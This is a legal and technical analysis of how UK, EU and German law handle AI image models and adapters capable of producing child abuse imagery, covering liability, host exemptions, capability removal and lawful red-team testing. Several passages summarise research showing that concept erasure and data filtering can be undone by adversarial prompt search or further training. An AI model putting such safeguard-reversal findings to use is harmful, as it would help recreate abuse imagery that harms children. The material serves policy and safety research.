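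When files produce prohibited content only in combination, it is difficult to say which one is responsible. Suppose two files together produce illegal pictures in 60 per cent of attempts, and neither produces any without the other. Adding either file to the other raises the rate by 60 percentage points, so a court applying the uplift test would attribute the entire result to each file, even if two strangers had made them for harmless purposes.

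File D doesn't raise this problem, because its maker wanted abuse imagery and section 46A covers things made to facilitate the creation of such imagery. If all the components have innocent origins, the prosecution would have to focus on what the owner did with them. A saved configuration that links the files for the prohibited purpose might count as a "thing" the owner made, since the word includes information in electronic form. Files that are only stored in the same folder would be much weaker evidence.

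### Names, descriptions and messages

Much of the best evidence of purpose may come from outside the weights. Mai and colleagues expect future cases to rely on where a model circulated, how its seller advertised it, and any prompts and filenames on the seized device. An advertisement that offers an adapter for making abuse images is more direct evidence of the adapter's purpose than any classifier can provide.

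An innocent file name is much weaker evidence of what a model is for than an incriminating one, because anyone can give a file an innocent name. Africa and colleagues collected the descriptions and embedded training records of 63,288 image adapters from a large hosting site. About 21 per cent of the adapters came from software that records the training in detail, including information about the image dataset. Another 45 per cent came from software that records little more than the base model, the length of training and one word that activates the adapter. An adapter may therefore lack an incriminating record only because the software that made it doesn't save those details.

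An explicit filename, or a message thanking the seller, would also badly damage an owner's defence that he had no cause to suspect what the adapter was. A result from Gaussian probing would hardly count against that defence, since he could not have seen it when he downloaded the file.

If the laptop has none of this, the prosecution has only a classifier's result and perhaps a comparison with the base model. That would justify further investigation, but on the present evidence it should not be enough for a conviction.

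### The lack of prosecutions

Mai and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that there were no prosecutions to draw on in either England and Wales or the United States. No charge under section 46A appears to have become public by early December. It is harder to be sure about the United States, because a charge in a Tennessee county court could easily go unreported outside the state.

The British offence may not be in force yet, although YJLC expected it to start on 29 June 2026. Prosecutors will probably begin with defendants who also have illegal pictures or incriminating messages, since those cases are easier to prove. Such defendants have less reason to contest the charge about the model, so it could be years before a court has to decide without such evidence what an adapter was made for.

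## Who is responsible once weights are published

Proving what an adapter was made for does not settle who is responsible for it, because several people may have handled the files by the time police find them. Suppose a company publishes File B, the general-purpose image model, on a model-sharing website. Thousands of people download it. One of them uses it to train File D, the adapter made for abuse imagery, and uploads that to the same website. Someone else downloads both files and uses them together to make an illegal picture.

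The table assumes that Britain's new tool offence, section 46A, is in force.

| Step | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Company publishes B | Supplies a general-purpose model, which is not a CSA image-generator | Needs adequate safeguards if it puts B on the market as an AI system |
| Website hosts B and D | Exempt for D until it knows what D is, and afterwards if it removes D promptly | Not clearly covered by the AI Act, but can lose its immunity if it knowingly leaves illegal content online |
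| Someone downloads B | Possesses a lawful model | No rule against possession |
| Someone trains and uploads D | Makes, possesses and supplies a CSA image-generator | Banned if he markets D as part of an AI system, otherwise a matter for national law |
| User runs B with D | Possesses a CSA image-generator and makes an illegal image | Mainly a matter for national criminal law |

The company that published B is fairly safe under section 46A because it did not make the model for abuse. Another English offence, under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, comes closer to applying. A person commits it by doing something that could assist a crime, believing that someone will commit the crime and that the act will assist it. Most developers of open image models know that some users will misuse them. They could argue in their defence that they acted reasonably, which would probably depend on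 their safeguards. No prosecutor appears to have brought such a case.

### The British exemptions for internet companies

Section 46B, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* places next to the main offence, exempts internet companies that merely carry or store other people's files. A broadband provider commits no offence by transmitting an adapter for a customer if it did not start the transmission, choose the recipient or change the file. A company that keeps temporary copies (a cache) to speed up later downloads is also exempt. To stay exempt, it must promptly delete or block its copy once it knows that the original is no longer available or that a court or public authority has ordered its removal.

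Model-sharing websites would rely on the exemption for hosts. A website may store a CSA image-generator that a user uploaded if it did not know what the file was at the time and promptly removes the file or blocks access once it knows. The exemption does not cover uploads by people acting under the website's authority or control, such as its own staff.

This is more generous than the defence for other suppliers, who must prove that they had no cause to suspect what they were supplying. Website operators with good reason to be suspicious are still exempt until they actually know. That gives careless operators some reason not to look, although English courts generally treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge.

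Section 46B does not define "promptly". According to the government's overview of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, platforms will have 48 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent. A court might reasonably expect a website to act at least as fast against a tool for making child abuse images.

The exemption for hosts covers only storage, but some websites also run models for their users. A website that ran File D on its own servers would be supplying it as a service and would probably have to rely on the ordinary defences.

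Section 77 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to provide, maintain or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual exploitation and abuse. The maximum sentence is ten years. An administrator who ran a forum so that members could buy adapters like File D could therefore face twice the maximum sentence of the person who made them. Section 77 was also still marked as prospective in August.

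### Model-sharing websites under EU law

Gorwa and Veale argue that model-sharing websites fall between the EU's main digital laws. The AI Act focuses on people who develop or use AI systems, and a website that hosts other people's models does neither. It might count as a distributor, but that would clash with the rules that protect online platforms from liability for their users' uploads.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, as in Britain, a host is protected if it does not know about illegal content and acts quickly once it finds out. A complaint has to be precise enough for a careful operator to recognise the problem without a detailed legal or factual investigation. Such a complaint would be easy to make about File D if its maker advertised its purpose, but much harder if he gave the file an innocent name.

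The Digital Services Act's heaviest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub, a software-sharing site, reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023. Even so, Gorwa and Veale note that EU product-safety law lets AI regulators order takedowns.

Operating a criminal trading platform is also an offence in Germany. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think this offence might apply to a website that hosts a model made to produce CSAM, but German courts have not yet clarified its scope.

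### What a developer can do after release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, improve its filters or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this with the copies people have downloaded.

In recital 12, the European Union ties a provider's corrective measures to how it distributes the system, which allows for this difference. The recital suggests following up on misuse and reporting it only for providers that keep effective control. The developer of File B might instead withdraw a faulty version, publish a safer one and warn the websites that host copies, although the recital does not list these steps.

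The allowance covers only what developers of open models do after something goes wrong, so it doesn't imply a lighter duty overall. They still need safeguards that reliably prevent the output, and a developer who can't fix a model later has more reason to get it right before release. Some safeguards are separate from the weights, so they offer little protection once people can download the model. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its rules, but not from the bans in Article 5.

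The rule limits a developer's responsibility for other people's changes. It applies when users can get illegal output "without requiring significant technical modification", but the regulation does not define "significant". If File B produces abuse imagery only after someone has retrained it extensively, its developer has not broken the rule. The person who retrained it may be responsible instead.

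Adapters make this limit hard to apply. File D may take considerable work to train but almost none to add to B. B's developer could be responsible for what the two files do together if regulators look at the end user's effort, but responsibility is more likely to fall on D's maker if they look at how much the model has changed.

It seems fairer to look at the change in the model, since a developer's compliance would otherwise depend on what strangers upload later. But an adapter should not excuse a developer whose model could already produce the material easily.

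The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Hardly any adapter would reach that threshold, so it would be a poor way to decide who is responsible for a model that can generate prohibited content. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that the original developer is harder to hold liable under German criminal law because they are further removed from the person who commits the crime.

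### Copies that nobody can recall

After a website removes a file, anyone who kept a downloaded copy can upload it again. Suppose 10,000 people download an adapter before the website takes it down, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of keeping a copy. The chance that none of them keeps one is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

Keeping a copy can also become illegal. Possession continues as long as someone has the file, so a man who lawfully downloaded File D in 2024 can be guilty if he still knowingly has it when section 46A comes into force. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains no grace period for existing owners, and no court appears to have ruled on how it applies to them.

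Someone who chose to download the adapter would mainly have to rely on the defence that he had no cause to suspect what it was. That defence might be open to someone who copied thousands of models in bulk without looking at most of them, but not to someone who picked an adapter with an explicit description.

Before Britain banned zombie-style knives in September 2024, the government ran a scheme for people to hand them in. A file is easier to get rid of because its owner can delete it at home. Under *Porter*, a person no longer possesses a deleted file that they cannot recover. The gap between Royal Assent and the start of the offence also gives some warning to people who hear about the new law. Most owners of open models have nothing to delete, because File B remains lawful.

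### Conduct abroad

The developer, the website and the users may all be in different countries. Section 46A applies to UK nationals and companies abroad, but it is less useful against someone with no connection to Britain who trains an adapter overseas. English courts can generally try a case if a substantial part of the crime took place in England, so a foreigner who sells to English customers is probably more exposed to prosecution than one who posts a file for anyone to download.

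Section 77 covers UK nationals and companies anywhere in the world. It also covers UK residents if what they did was a crime in the country where they did it, and it can apply to people who move to the UK afterwards.

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, but regulators may be unable to collect a fine from an anonymous developer.

German criminal law may reach much further. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that aiding a crime counts as taking place both where the helper acts and where the main crime happens. A developer abroad could therefore be liable for helping a user in Germany commit a crime. German prosecutors may even be able to pursue CSAM offences that took place entirely abroad and involved no Germans, though finding and extraditing the suspect would still be difficult.

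### How model-sharing websites have acted

In 2022, a researcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from a message board known for extremism, to Hugging Face. The company had no suitable content policy at the time. Gorwa and Veale report that its chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and without the feature that let visitors try it. The company later blocked access completely. Under its June 2023 policy, it considers where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it.

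In 2019, GitHub acted quickly against copies of DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures of women, but several copies still appeared to be available there in autumn 2023.

Civitai launched in late 2022 with almost no moderation. When it introduced stricter rules in 2023, some users rushed to save models before they disappeared. In 2024 it launched Vault, a private storage feature that let users keep access to models it had deleted from the site. A website that knowingly left a CSA image-generator in storage like this would lose the protection of section 46B, because it would not have removed the file or disabled access to it.

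Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that in May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users then archived more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, whose policy prohibited sexual content made without consent. Some stayed online for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

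In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched the two websites for terms often associated with sexual deepfakes or abuse imagery, and found more than 29,000 models. A suggestive name doesn't prove what a model does, so the count only roughly indicates how many models moderators should check.

Websites can also remove too much. Gorwa and Veale describe how, in 2023, Hugging Face took down a model that imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader, citing a licence that prohibited political use. When the Chinese authorities asked GitHub to take down similar models in 2021, GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide.

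### How developers' choices affect misuse

Kamachee and colleagues also examined whether developers' decisions influence how people use open video models. In October 2025 they identified ten popular families of these models on Hugging Face, each with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. After looking at over 50 websites, apps and chat groups, they chose sources where they could count search results: six Reddit forums, Civitai and an archive of Civitai models. They then compared each family's share of the sexual results with its share of the other results.

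A few model families accounted for most of the sexual results. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for about 40 per cent of results on the sexual Reddit forums and 16 per cent on the ordinary ones. On Civitai it accounted for 94 per cent of sexual videos and 91 per cent of other videos, so its share of sexual videos there mostly reflected its general popularity.

Three generations of the image model Stable Diffusion provide better evidence about developers' choices. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2.x, then appears to have included it again for a later version, SDXL.

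| Version | Adult content in training data | Derivatives on Civitai tagged as sexual | Sexual derivatives per ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Apparently included again | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Filtering probably made a difference, but the raw counts overstate it. The ratios imply that version 2.x had only about 930 ordinary derivatives, compared with roughly 76,000 for version 1.x, so people used 2.x much less for everything. Some abandoned it because of the filtering, but Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design may also have contributed. The fall in the ratio from 0.49 to 0.20 is a more cautious measure of filtering's effect.

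Most of the ten developers reported little about how they had tried to prevent sexual misuse. Alibaba's technical report had one sentence on filtering. None of the ten mentioned testing whether further training made a model easier to misuse, although much of the misuse involves modified versions. Five of the ten licences prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery, but a developer can hardly enforce a licence against someone running a model at home.

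The study uses adult sexual content as a proxy for abuse and counts search results, not illegal pictures, so it can't show how much CSAM any of these models has produced. Kamachee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers who release capable video models without adequate filtering or other safeguards foreseeably contribute to harm that they could have reduced. An EU regulator could use this evidence to argue that misuse of a similar model was "reasonably foreseeable".

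### The dispute over open release

In early 2024, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging an open-weight release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing technology. They found too little research to estimate that risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks.

The evidence on sexual imagery has grown. Kamachee and colleagues found no sign that people had widely used DALL-E 2, a closed image model released in April 2022, to make fake intimate images of particular people. Versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for this after its open release that August. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, about fourteen times as many as in 2023, but that figure covers several kinds of exploitation and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models.

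The first capable open image models therefore probably added substantial risk. Another model of similar quality would add less, because offenders can keep using the old ones. A release can still add considerable risk if it makes something new possible, as the open video models did.

Open weights also have benefits. Researchers outside the large companies need them to study a model in detail, and much of the evidence on memorisation and on detecting illegal adapters comes from open models. Open release also prevents a few companies from deciding what everyone else may create. Kamachee and colleagues accept these benefits and do not call for a ban.

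The main drawback of publishing weights is that the developer can't monitor or recall the model. Keeping a model closed helps only if the company uses its control over it. In January 2026, people used Grok, a closed model, to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images in one hour. Its owner restricted some of this after a public backlash, but could not have done so for copies running on users' own computers.

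Kamachee and colleagues use a comparison with online piracy to answer the argument that safeguards on new models are pointless while unsafe ones remain available. One study they cite found that removing links to pirated content from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, even though determined users could still find it. The comparison is persuasive for casual misuse, such as teenagers making fake nude pictures of classmates, but less so for members of a dark-web forum who already have the tools they want.

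A developer can reduce the risk by first offering a model through its own service, studying how people misuse it, and publishing the weights later. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that this may be harder for academics and small companies. These developers could still filter the training data and, before publishing, test how easily others could adapt the model for abuse, although the law limits how far they can test for CSAM.

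## Whether removing a capability changes a model's legal status

File E on the laptop is File B, the general-purpose image model, after somebody has tried to remove its ability to produce abuse imagery. A model may have this ability, traces of illegal pictures it learned from, or both, and either can remain after the other is gone. Some legal tests depend on the ability and others on the traces, so the legal effect of a removal depends on which was removed.

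### Four ways to remove a capability

Developers have four main kinds of method:

- **Filtering training data** means leaving out certain pictures or text before training. It can't change a model that already exists, so the developer has to train a new one.
- **Unlearning particular data** means changing a trained model so that it resembles one that never learned from certain items.
- **Suppressing a concept** means changing the weights so that the model is less likely to produce a kind of content, whichever training items taught it to do so.
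- **Refusals and output filters** stop a request or a result from getting through. Developers train a model to refuse, whereas a filter is a separate program that checks the prompt or the picture and leaves the weights as they were.

A. Feder Cooper, who co-wrote *The Files Are in the Computer*, also led a large group of computer scientists and lawyers studying these methods. Their paper, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes removing the influence of training data from suppressing unwanted output. People often call both "unlearning", which makes it easy to promise removal when the method only suppresses output.

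### The formal standard for unlearning

The surest way to make a model forget a picture is to delete the picture and train again from scratch. That can be prohibitively expensive, so researchers look for cheaper procedures and ask how closely the result resembles a retrained model. The usual definition, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) set it out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, requires that for every set R of possible weights:

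Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The terms are:

- **D** is the full training set, **S** is the part the model should forget, and **D∖S** is everything else.
- **A** is the training procedure, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) is the retrained one.
- **U** is the unlearning procedure, which starts from the original model, the forget set and the training data.
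- **R** is any collection of possible weights, such as all those from which someone could recover a particular photograph.
- **ε** (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ in proportion.
- **δ** (delta) is a small extra allowance. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) describes it as a small probability that the strict guarantee fails.

The definition uses probabilities because training involves chance, for example in the order of the pictures. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.001 and 20 per cent of retrained models would have some property, then between about 18 and 22 per cent of unlearned models must have it. When ε and δ are both zero, unlearned and retrained models are statistically identical, which *The Unseen Threat* (2026) calls exact unlearning.

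This standard could be very useful to a defendant. Suppose a retrained model would never contain a recoverable copy of a certain illegal photograph. If R is the set of weights that do contain one, the right-hand side of the formula equals δ. With the same δ of 0.001, the unlearning procedure would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a recoverable copy, so a prosecutor could hardly prove possession.

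Few developers of image models could offer such a proof. Bogen and colleagues explain that nearly all the approximate methods that come with proofs were designed for older kinds of AI, such as programs that sort pictures into categories. Exact methods that need less computing than full retraining usually work only if the developer trained the model in a special way from the start.

### Why forgetting pictures may not remove the ability

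Triantafillou and colleagues think the standard definition of unlearning describes "untraining", which reverses the effect of particular examples. They illustrate this with a shape-recognition model that must forget two circles and a star. The model will still recognise the circles because its training set contained plenty of others, but it may no longer recognise the star because there were few other stars.

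The same could happen with File C, the model with illegal images in its training set. A developer who removed all the influence of those images would get something like File B, which can still produce abuse imagery by combining what it learned from lawful pictures. Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for a more ambitious goal, a model that resembles one trained without any example of the unwanted behaviour. Even meeting that goal would not remove the ability to produce abuse imagery if only the examples of such imagery were excluded and the lawful pictures remained.

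Bogen and colleagues give a harmless example. The developers of an image model called CommonCanvas trained it only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the training set included people's personal photographs with him in them.

A model that has memorised a photograph may refuse every request for it, but the photograph is still in the weights. This also matters for possession, because suppression can make a photograph much harder to extract without removing it.

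### The evidence from language models

The most encouraging evidence comes from text models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data. Their stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. They tested the models on related but harmless biology, and on unrelated subjects, to check for side effects.

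The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions and showed no noticeable loss elsewhere. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Some stopped working even when the researchers trained the model further on unrelated, harmless text, so an ordinary customer might accidentally undo them.

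This is a strong result, but the longest attempts took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used about 305 million tokens of text, less than 0.1 per cent of the amount in the original training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what someone could do with weeks to spend on the task. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if a user supplied it, and none of the safeguards withstood every combination of tests.

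*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering becomes more effective as language models get larger. It calls for studies of models with more than 7 billion weights and recommends against relying on filtering as the only safeguard.

### The evidence from image models

Filtering looks much less effective for pictures. One proposal is to remove all pictures of children from the training data, so that the model cannot combine them with adult sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* tested this idea, first by comparing more than 20 automated ways of finding pictures of children in a dataset. The best found 94 per cent of them, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions.

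The researchers then trained image models on filtered and unfiltered data and tested them with a lawful stand-in for prohibited content, a child wearing glasses. Filtering made the image harder to generate, but no more than 12 prompts gave a high chance of success. The children generated by filtered models looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Anyone with access to the weights could reverse the protection, even if the filter had missed nothing. The researchers concluded that current filters give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

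Filtering also made the models less useful to ordinary users, who got worse images of playgrounds, and of young women when they asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

The results probably differ from those in *Deep Ignorance* because the tasks differ. Expertise in biology consists of many separate facts, and a model that never learned them would need a lot of further training to acquire it. A picture of a child wearing glasses combines two familiar things, and a filtered image model has still learned most of what it needs to generate one. If this explanation is right, the success of filtering in biology is little evidence that it would work for CSAM.

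*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, treats the effect of partial filtering as an open problem. Earlier research suggests that a model needs a certain number of examples before it can combine two concepts, so an imperfect filter might still help. But nobody knows whether removing even 99.9 per cent of the relevant images would be enough.

Suppressing a concept in a trained image model is cheaper than retraining, and it often looks successful until someone tests it thoroughly. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tried seven methods of erasing ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With every method, a classifier recognised the erased concept in fewer than 5 per cent of the pictures generated from ordinary prompts. When the researchers searched for inputs that would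 bring the concept back, that figure rose as high as 71 per cent.

The method with the 71 per cent result also did the least damage to other concepts, which the classifier still recognised 75 per cent of the time. Two other methods kept the erased concept below 7 per cent in the same searches, but the classifier then recognised unrelated concepts only about 52 or 53 per cent of the time. A method that did well in one kind of test often did badly in another.

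Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and newer models may behave differently. But a developer who tests only with ordinary prompts could easily conclude that an ability is gone when it is only hidden.

### Whether unlearning can deliver what policy asks of it

Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers expect too much of these methods. A company can't find and delete the weights that hold one picture the way it can delete a customer's record from a database. Retraining without the picture doesn't guarantee what the new model will produce. Suppression makes some outputs less likely but doesn't rule them out. Any of these methods may also damage abilities that nobody wanted to remove.

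People can put harmless outputs to harmful use, as when a chemistry explanation helps someone make a poison. This matters less for CSAM because the image itself is illegal, whatever anyone does with it.

One proposal is to ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts. A regulator might expect the company to remove certain training data and suppress related output, and then not seek large fines if similar output still appeared. Under this proposal, removal may be necessary when a training set includes CSAM, but it won't be sufficient.

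Kale and colleagues want a stricter standard. They write that CSAM "requires exact unlearning", with a guarantee that the illegal images have no effect on what the model produces. Victims have a good claim to that guarantee for their own photographs. But exact unlearning would not stop a model from combining lawful pictures into illegal ones, a problem the same paper describes at length. Most existing models would also have to be retrained from scratch, perhaps by companies that have lost interest in them.

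*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) argues for certifying what a model produces rather than what data it learned from. By this standard, a model that learned from someone's data but provably rarely reveals it is better than one that never saw the data but might reveal the same facts anyway. The paper also warns that a company could forge a training history to show that certain data was not used, so a regulator could not rely on the company's records alone.

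They go too far in arguing that even certified similarity to a retrained model guarantees nothing about outputs. The criticism is fair for methods that only measure the distance between two sets of weights, since a tiny change in the weights can have a large effect. But the formal definition does constrain outputs, because it covers every set R of possible weights, including the set of all weights that would produce a particular picture. Their better argument is that the retrained model may itself produce things nobody wants.

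The statistical guarantees that Alkhatib and colleagues recommend for certifying outputs generally assume that future requests resemble those in the test. Someone trying to obtain abuse imagery will look for requests that nobody tested, and anyone who has the weights can change the model. Such a certificate would therefore mean more for a model on a company's own servers than for one that people can download.

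*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) argues that unlearning could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act if researchers and policymakers first address the technical and legal gaps. The paper was written before the Act banned systems that produce CSAM. That ban requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of illegal output, which is closer to a best-efforts standard than to a requirement of exact unlearning.

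### Four methods and four legal tests

The table uses the recovery reading of convertible data, under which weights count as an image only if someone can recover a particular illegal image from them. "Unlawful origin" means a regulator or court objects to the model because its developer trained it on illegal images. No court has applied any of these tests to a model after capability removal, so the entries are inferences from the rules and the evidence.

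| Method | Convertible data | Purpose | Adequate safeguards | Unlawful origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Strong protection, except for pictures the filter missed | Some evidence that the developer had no criminal purpose | Helps, but current filters look weak for open image models | Avoids the problem if the filter caught every illegal picture |
| Unlearning particular data | Strong protection if the picture is no longer recoverable | Little effect | Little help alone, because lawful pictures can teach the same ability | Cures the problem only if the developer can show that no influence remains |
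| Suppressing a concept | Helps only if it puts the picture out of the owner's reach | Little effect | Helps if restoring the ability takes enough effort | No effect |
| Refusals and output filters | A filter leaves any memorised picture in place, and a refusal may only hide it | Little effect | Useful on a company's servers, weaker for downloadable models | No effect |

Under section 46A, the British offence covering tools made to generate abuse imagery, a general-purpose model is lawful whether or not the capability has been removed. An adapter made for abuse imagery may stay illegal even after someone disables it, so its owner would be much safer deleting it.

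Removing a capability could matter more to the legal position of someone who restores it. Anyone who restores it in order to make abuse images has adapted a model for that use, which section 46A prohibits. They would also find it harder to claim that they had merely downloaded an ordinary image generator.

When the legal objection is to a model's unlawful origin, Bogen and colleagues think approximate methods would probably not satisfy a law that requires removing specific training data. Suppression would not satisfy such a law, however well it worked.

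### File E

The person who has File E on his laptop gains almost nothing from the removal. On most views he could already lawfully keep File B, and he still has it on the same laptop, so he can make the same pictures as before.

Removing the ability could decide whether a model's owner is guilty only under the latent-ability reading, which treats a model as an illegal image if it could produce one. That reading would make the owner's legal position very unstable, because a lawful file could become contraband if a stranger found a new way to restore the ability, even though the owner had done nothing to the file.

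A company that offers File E to the public has more to gain from suppressing the ability. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can combine suppression with refusals and filters. If it publishes the weights, its compliance with the EU rule may depend on whether further training counts as "significant technical modification". If further training counts, the company mainly has to show that users can't restore the ability with prompts or other minor changes. Otherwise, evidence on image models suggests that few current methods would be adequate.

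Matching the state of the art is only one of the two conditions in the European Union's recital 12, so a company could not excuse weak protection by showing that everyone else's was equally weak. If the best available method does not reduce illegal output enough, the company might have to keep the model on its own servers.

If File E had started as File C, its owner might still possess a memorised photograph after suppression alone. The developer would need to make the model unlearn the illegal images or retrain it without them, and then deal separately with its ability to make new ones.

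### What researchers would need to measure

Studies of removal usually measure whether a model still produces a concept, which is not quite the criterion in any of the legal tests. For convertible data, the relevant question is whether a specific image can be recovered, which Mai and colleagues examine. A useful experiment would be to apply a removal method to a model known to have memorised certain lawful photographs, then count how many of them people could still extract. Whether the model could generate similar photographs would be irrelevant.

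The EU test calls for a measure of effort. The researchers who tested child filtering propose treating a model as secure against a given adversary if:

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

t₁ is the time it takes to adapt the model, t₂ is the time to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen probability of success. The developer sets t_max, which might be 20 years. For open weights, the researchers suggest that adapting the model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch.

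A regulator could use a measure like this to define "significant technical modification", though probably with a lower threshold. The threshold would need regular updating because the time required to restore a capability falls as computers and software improve. It would also help if researchers reported the longest restoration attempt they made, as O'Brien and colleagues do, since "resistant" means little without that figure.

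A purpose test gives researchers little reason to work on removal. It makes better ways to detect specialised models more valuable, because they can help show what someone made a model for.

### How the law could discourage repair

These rules could give developers bad incentives. Nobody appears to have documented the following effects, so they are inferences from how the rules work.

A developer that searches its model and finds a memorised abuse photograph can no longer use the English defence of having had no cause to suspect it. One that never looks may keep that defence, at least until someone else publishes a warning. The EU rule instead encourages audits, because a provider needs evidence that its safeguards are effective. Legislators could reduce this conflict by protecting developers who promptly report and deal with what they find.

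Developers routinely save earlier versions of a model, called checkpoints, so they can compare results or undo a mistake. Unlearning produces a new file and leaves those checkpoints unchanged. If one of them contains a recoverable illegal photograph, the developer could still be guilty of possessing it even after fixing the public version.

The formal definition makes this worse, because the unlearning procedure U takes the forget set S as an input. A developer might need the illegal photographs to make the model unlearn them, even though it has every legal reason to delete them immediately. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar tension for filters, which may need information about the material they are meant to block. Organisations legally permitted to hold the photographs could help, but they would need access to the developer's model.

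Finally, a developer may decide that deleting a model is safer than repairing it. Deletion is cheap and avoids an argument about whether any influence remains. It may be the right result for a careless company, and some victims would probably prefer it. But it gives companies little reason to pay for research on repair, and it does nothing about copies that people have already downloaded. For a popular open model, releasing a repaired version that works well enough to replace the old one might protect more people than deleting the old one while users keep running their own copies.

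## What researchers may lawfully test

Red-teaming, in which testers try to misuse a system so that its developer can fix the weaknesses, is routine for most other AI risks, but testing for CSAM this way can be a crime. For example, a developer could test whether File E can still produce abuse imagery by prompting it for some. If the capability removal has failed, the test will create an image that is illegal to make.

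A short run of attempts that produces no illegal pictures proves little. If each attempt has the same independent chance r of producing one, then after n clean attempts a tester can be 95 per cent confident that r is below the value at which (1 − r)^n = 0.05. That value is about 3 in 1,000 after 1,000 clean attempts, and about 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. But if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, making 30,000 attempts would create three illegal pictures on average. Even then, as *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* points out, nobody can try every possible prompt, and current theory can't prove what an image model is unable to do.

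The model under test may itself be illegal to hold. A researcher who studies File D, the adapter made for abuse imagery, has to possess it, which section 46A prohibits unless a defence applies. A company could argue that safety testing falls under the crime-prevention defence, which is also available for the offence of making abuse images, but no court appears to have accepted that argument for routine product testing. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, dated November 2025, describes companies as "legally blocked" from testing for this material, or at significant legal risk if they do.

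### The British testing defence

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this problem. It lets ministers make regulations that give a defence to people the government has authorised to test technology. The tests must investigate whether the technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. That covers both examining what File D is for and testing what File E can still do.

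Section 112 lists the offences the defence can cover. In England and Wales they include making, sharing and possessing indecent images of children, all the section 46A offences, and possessing a paedophile manual. Regulations could therefore protect a laboratory that retrains File E to see whether the lost ability returns, even if the retraining counts as adapting it for a prohibited use. Training a better filter on illegal images is a harder case because it is not testing, although the section also covers activities "in connection with" a test.

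An earlier version of the Bill allowed tests only for child sexual abuse material. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government was extending the testing power to cover advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. The power does not cover section 58 of the Terrorism Act, so a laboratory that tests whether a language model gives out terrorist instructions would have to rely on that Act's defence of reasonable excuse.

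Section 111 lets ministers choose the testers. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and the earlier memorandum adds civil servants. Neither document mentions universities, though Section 111 does not exclude them. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet confirms that ministers could permit organisations to possess CSA image-generators for testing.

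Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. The regulations may also make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they do not vote on individual authorisations. The UK government justifies this by saying that the conditions will be technical and that it may need to authorise new testers quickly.

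The defence does not exist yet. Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only grant the power to create it and set no deadline for doing so. In November, Mai and colleagues described the defence as "not yet operational", and no regulations appear to have followed by early December. A British company that runs these tests today takes the same legal risk as before.

### The European exception

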